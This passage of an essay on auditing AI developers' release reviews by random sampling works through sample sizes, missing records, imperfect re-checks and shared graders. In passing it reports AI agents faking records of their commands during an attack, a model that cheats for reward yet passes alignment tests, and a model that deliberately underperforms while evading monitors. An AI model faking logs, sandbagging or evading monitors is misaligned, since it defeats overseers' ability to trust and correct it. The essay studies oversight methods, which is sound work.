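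Auditors can usually find procedural errors by comparing dated records with the rules, but a developer with lax rules will break few of them. It would help if auditors could set their own criteria instead of simply validating the company's chosen approach, as Brundage and colleagues want.

It may be impossible to know whether a review contained a substantive error. A release that causes no incident may still be unsafe, because its dangers may not have come to light yet. Suppose a wrongly cleared model has a 10% chance of causing a visible incident within a year (another invented figure). If all 20 releases were wrongly cleared, there would still be a 12% chance of a year without an incident. A year without incidents therefore couldn't rule out, at 95% confidence, that all 20 clearances were wrong.

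Auditors can instead ask narrower questions, such as whether the evidence available at the time supported the conclusion, or whether today's tests contradict it. Some cases will remain undecided. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) includes a category for such cases in its rules for when an AI agent may adopt changes to itself. A change that seems to bring a large improvement can remain "inconclusive" if the audit sample is small. Auditors of release reviews could use the same category, but they should count inconclusive cases as errors when they calculate a limit. Otherwise, the claim covers only the decisions that were easy to judge.

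### A complete list

The list of decisions to sample from must include every decision the claim covers, and the developer must finalize it before the sample is drawn. This includes emergency approvals, waivers, decisions that no review was needed, and decisions about internal use, such as the one to leave a model unmonitored before the Hugging Face attack.

Election auditors draw ballots using a *manifest*, which lists the containers and how many ballots each one holds. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) shows that several kinds of audit lose their guarantee if the manifest misstates batch sizes by an amount comparable to the winning margin. Audits of release reviews could be just as fragile, since 18 wrong decisions missing from the list would make a claim of "at most 17 wrong" false.

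AI developers' records have gaps, and even a tiny gap can contain the most dangerous activity. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a three-week assessment at Anthropic, in which METR found that the company's internal monitoring covered only traffic from its coding tool, Claude Code, and missed all calls to subagents, the helper agents that a model starts. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

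Auditors can test the list by picking deployments at random from an independent record, such as logs of which models ran on the company's computers, and looking for the approval of each one. If they drew 59 deployments and found an approval for every one, they could claim with 95% confidence that under 5% of the logged deployments had no recorded approval.

The list also needs a consistent unit, such as one question about one version of a model at one time. Otherwise the developer could lower its error rate by recording hundreds of trivial approvals separately. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* requires each uncertainty calculation to use a sampling unit registered in advance, and an auditor could require the same.

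### The draw and the missing records

The developer must not be able to draw the sample or predict it. If the developer draws it, staff can redraw until they get a sample they like. If staff can predict it, they can take extra care over the decisions the auditor will see.

One solution is for the developer to give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the list and all the records, which would reveal any later change. The auditor rolls dice in front of witnesses only after receiving the fingerprint, then enters the result into a published program that selects the entries. Anyone with the list can repeat the selection.

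Some records will be missing. An election audit can draw a ballot that appears on the manifest but isn't in its container. *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) proposes replacing it with whatever ballot would count most strongly against the reported result, and proves that this keeps the audit's stated risk limit valid. The equivalent audit of a release review would count a missing record as an error.

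Counting missing records as errors can change the result greatly. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack together, and Charnock and colleagues report that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. If 27 of 275 sampled records were missing and the auditor ignored them, the other 248 clean checks would give a limit of 1.1%. Counting the 27 as errors gives a limit of about 13%. Under a gentler rule, a developer could pass by losing its worst files, although this rule may seem harsh on a developer whose computers crashed.

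*Transect* (2026), a tool for reviewing long AI transcripts, calculates its spot-check rate from completed reviews only. That is reasonable for a diagnostic summary, but a safety claim should also count unfinished reviews as errors.

### What one error should trigger

The auditor and the developer should also agree, before drawing the sample, on what happens if it contains an error. With one error in 275, the limit rises from 17 wrong sub-decisions to 28, or 1.6%. The developer can then no longer claim a rate under 1%, and it can't restore that claim by fixing the error and drawing a new sample.

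Even if only four of the 1,800 sub-decisions were wrong, the developer would fail a plan that allows no errors almost half the time. A plan that allows one error needs 427 checks to support the same claim, and the developer would fail it 24% of the time. The auditor has to choose between the plans before checking any sub-decisions.

Auditors of AI systems often decide which cases to examine, and when to stop, as they go along. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note that such audits often cover only 10 to 50 cases and violate the assumptions of ordinary statistical tests. The paper offers tests designed for such audits. An auditor who wants to be able to stop early should use a method of this kind instead of the fixed-sample formula.

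The developer should also find the cause of any error and search the whole list for other decisions the same cause could have affected, as PG&E's engineers did with the tubing supports at Diablo Canyon. If the error is severe, the developer may need to restrict or withdraw the model at once. Charnock and colleagues recommend making a senior safety employee formally accountable for responding to findings and taking serious or unresolved ones to the board.

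Even a clean result covers only the period and process that the auditor sampled. The 275 checks could support the claim that at most 17 of last year's 1,800 sub-decisions were wrong, but not the claim that "our reviews are 99% reliable", because the second claim also covers future reviews, which may use different tests on different models.

### Re-checks that miss errors

The limit of 17 assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If the re-check sensitivity is lower and the misses are independent, the limits are as follows:

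| Re-check sensitivity | Limit after 275 clean checks | Clean checks needed for "under 1% wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 (0.9%) | 275 |
| 0.8 | 22 (1.2%) | 344 |
| 0.5 | 37 (2.1%) | 551 |
| 0.25 | 76 (4.2%) | 1,104 |

Auditors need the original evidence to recognise errors, but that evidence may itself be false. During the Hugging Face attack, agents learned to fake the record of their commands. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators found faked records in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. An auditor who only reread those transcripts would be judging things that never happened.

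Auditors can measure their sensitivity by planting known cases, as some laboratories do with abnormal smears. Anthropic has a model called "Hacker-Opus" that tends to cheat to get reward. Charnock and colleagues report that the company's automated alignment tests didn't detect severe misalignment in it, although it showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Auditors who planted this model as a test case and relied on those tests would have missed it.

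### Shared graders and model families

Many sub-decisions in a release review depend on the same models and software. Developers often use one AI model to grade the outputs of another, run many tests with the same software, and build several releases from one underlying model. A fault in any of these shared components can make dozens of sub-decisions wrong at once.

Shared faults don't invalidate the limit of 17 if the auditor draws sub-decisions individually, because the calculation depends only on the draw being random. A random sample is also good at catching shared faults. If a faulty grader spoiled 30 of the 1,800 sub-decisions, a sample of 275 would miss all 30 only 0.7% of the time.

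The claim weakens if the auditor uses the same grader as the original review, because the re-check would repeat any mistakes the grader made. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, warns against multiplying the error probabilities of checkers that fail in the same ways. If 180 of the 1,800 sub-decisions relied on the shared grader, the auditor should treat all 180 as unchecked, which raises the limit from 17 to about 200, or 11%.

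Shared origins also matter when the claim is about a process instead of a finished list. *VeRA* (2026), for example, describes a method for generating new test problems. An expert audit of 209 generated problems found no errors, which gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate if the problems are independent. But problems in the same family share a program that calculates the answer. Counting each of the 149 families once raises the bound to 2.0%.

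A developer's models may fall into far fewer families than that. If all 1,800 sub-decisions came from 12 model families and the auditor found no errors in any of them, the zero-error rule would give an upper bound of 22% on the share of future families containing an error. Even this bound assumes that future families will resemble past ones.

The effective sample size used at Byron only roughly corrects for this. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* points out that it describes the precision of an average and doesn't determine the chance of finding no errors. In the paper's example, an auditor makes unlimited checks within a single batch, the average error rate is 10%, and the correlation between results is 0.1. The effective sample size suggests a 35% chance of finding no errors, but the actual chance is 47% if only some batches contain errors.

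Drawing whole batches gives a much weaker limit on the number of individual errors. Suppose the 1,800 sub-decisions fall into 60 batches of 30, and the auditor rechecks everything in nine randomly drawn batches. That is 270 checks, nearly the same number as before. If the auditor finds no errors, they can claim only that at most 15 of the 60 batches contain any. In the worst case, everything in those 15 batches is wrong, so there could be 450 wrong sub-decisions instead of 17.

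Batches are still the better choice when errors are visible only across several decisions. For example, two teams might each approve a weak safeguard because they expect the other team's safeguard to stop an attack. Batches also make sense when the auditor must rebuild an expensive test environment but can reuse it for the whole batch. In both cases, the auditor should draw the batches at random and state the claim in terms of batches.

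### What recent research covers

Nobody appears to have published a study in 2025 or 2026 that rechecks a random sample of a developer's release decisions. Several researchers have applied similar methods to other parts of AI auditing.

The closest work is *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026). The team built AI scanners that read transcripts of models taking tests and look for flaws in the tests, such as an answer left where the model can find it. They calculated that ruling out a flaw rate of 5% takes 59 clean transcripts for a reader who notices every flaw, about 75 for one who notices 80% of flaws and about 120 for one who notices half.

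Those figures agree with the formula for imperfect re-checks. For a limit of 2.5%, the paper also gives 99 transcripts with a perfect reader and 199 with one who notices half. But these sample sizes correspond to a limit of 3%. A limit of 2.5% would take 119 and 239 transcripts.

Mohl and colleagues describe a 50% detection rate as a conservative assumption for a scanner, but several of their scanners did worse. One detected only 17% of tool failures, though another detected 93% of the tests that models could pass by guessing. Repeated runs of one model also agreed with each other more than two different models did, so running the same scanner twice is a weak check.

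Measuring a scanner's sensitivity can require a lot of reading. Mohl and colleagues aimed for about 100 confirmed flaws, which would mean reading about 1,000 transcripts if one in ten had a flaw. To reduce the reading, they sampled both transcripts that a scanner had flagged and transcripts it hadn't, then weighted the results to account for each transcript's chance of selection. An auditor of release reviews could use a scanner the same way without giving up random selection.

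*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) uses "release" to mean letting an AI system deliver the result of a single task. Its method controls how often the system delivers a result it should have withheld, and does not address whether to clear a model for use.

Charnock and colleagues discuss randomly timed visits and random samples of training environments. They also list records of deployment decisions among the documents evaluators could examine. Developers could combine these ideas by letting evaluators draw a random sample of the decision records.

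### Keeping up with change

AI developers change their models and procedures so often that a year's decisions may not seem to form a single population. These changes weaken any prediction about next year, but not a claim about a fixed list of past decisions.

If the 1,800 sub-decisions are spread evenly over the year, auditors can draw 69 from each quarter's 450 instead of waiting until December. They can then make the same annual claim and find problems months earlier. A separate claim of "under 1% wrong" for every quarter would take 202 checks per quarter, or 808 a year instead of 276.

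*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) offers another approach to choosing which decisions to audit as they arrive. It aims to keep the errors that escape review below a target level. It works even if the decisions change in response to earlier audits, but assumes that an audit always reveals whether a decision was wrong.

Procedural findings will probably stay useful longer than substantive ones. Gomez and colleagues judge that assurance about a model's behaviour decays quickly, because people find new ways to get around its safeguards, while assurance about governance decays slowly. Evidence that staff follow the release procedure may therefore still be informative next year, when this year's test results are out of date.

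### Secrecy and cost

The sampled records could contain trade secrets or instructions for doing serious harm. Charnock and colleagues suggest having evaluators work on the company's premises and devices, limiting what they can take away, and delaying any move they make to a competitor. Sampling also reduces exposure, because the auditor sees 275 files instead of 1,800.

However, the developer must not replace a sensitive file with a less sensitive one. If it withholds a file, the auditor should count that file as an error, just like a missing record. Withholding five of the 275 files would raise the limit to about 3.6%, even if the rest were correct. The developer can then decide whether keeping each file secret is worth weakening the claim.

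The cost of an audit depends on what the auditor has to redo. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack but needed six. Their AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost roughly $400,000. Checking a sub-decision against its paperwork should cost far less, but repeating a laboratory study of biological risk could cost far more.

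To save money, auditors could check all 275 sub-decisions for procedural errors and a random 59 of them for substantive ones. If they found no errors, they could claim that at most 17 of the 1,800 sub-decisions broke the procedure and that at most 87 (4.8%) reached a false conclusion. Each claim would have 95% confidence, and the two together at least 90%. If each of the 275 checks took four hours, the total would be 1,100 hours, compared with the roughly 19,350 hours the NRC spent on direct inspection of Vogtle's Unit 3.

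### Behaving differently under audit

Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions where evaluators can't see them. Sampling past decisions helps because staff made them before anyone knew which ones the auditor would draw. Over time, though, staff may start writing their records with an auditor in mind, which could make staff more careful or just make the records tidier. Auditors can compare some of the sampled records with internal messages from the time and interview the people involved.

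Models may also behave differently when tested, and random selection can't correct for this. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its model Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform on tests in ways that evaded monitors built to catch it. They also report that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, mentioned being evaluated in 2% of cases at first and in over 20% later in training. If a model hides an ability from both the original reviewers and the auditor, the re-check sensitivity for that ability is zero. Records of the model's real use, or tests on versions saved earlier in training, may reveal more than repeating the original tests.

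### Combining full examination with a random sample

An error rate under 1% is not reassuring if one of the errors could cause a catastrophe. The solution is to examine all of the most dangerous decisions instead of sampling them. These would include findings that a model is below a dangerous capability threshold, and decisions to run a powerful model without monitoring.

Suppose the auditor puts 120 of the 1,800 sub-decisions in the highest-severity group, using criteria written before the draw. A combined audit could then look like this:

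| Group | Number | What the auditor checks | What the auditor can report if no errors turn up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final release decisions | 20 | All | No errors found in any of them, and the re-check sensitivity |
| Highest-severity sub-decisions | 120 | All | No errors found in any of them, and the re-check sensitivity |
| Other sub-decisions | 1,680 | 257 at random | At most 17 wrong, at 95% confidence, if the re-check catches every error |
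| Suspicious cases | As many as seem useful | Chosen by judgement | The number checked and how they were chosen, with no error rate |

The audit would cover 377 sub-decisions instead of 275. If the auditor could check only 275, checking the 120 severe ones would leave 155 random checks for the rest, and the limit would rise from 17 to 30. I think that would be a good trade for most developers, because an overlooked severe error matters far more than this increase in the limit on minor ones.

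The severity ranking can be wrong too. If five of the other 1,680 sub-decisions should have been in the highest group, the random sample would miss all five 44% of the time. The auditor should therefore put doubtful cases in the highest group from the start and reassess the severity of every sub-decision in the sample.

Auditors can use whatever clues they have to pick the suspicious cases. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests looking at results that only just passed or failed, and at successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, which may mean the model found a shortcut. The results of these targeted checks belong in a separate part of the report. *Transect* already does something similar by calculating its spot-check rate only from randomly selected reviews.

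The targeted checks can still disprove the limit from the random sample. If the random sample is clean but the auditor finds 20 errors among the other 1,680 sub-decisions by following clues, the claim that at most 17 were wrong is false. The auditor should then withdraw the limit and report the 20 errors. Random sampling produces a false limit up to 5% of the time.
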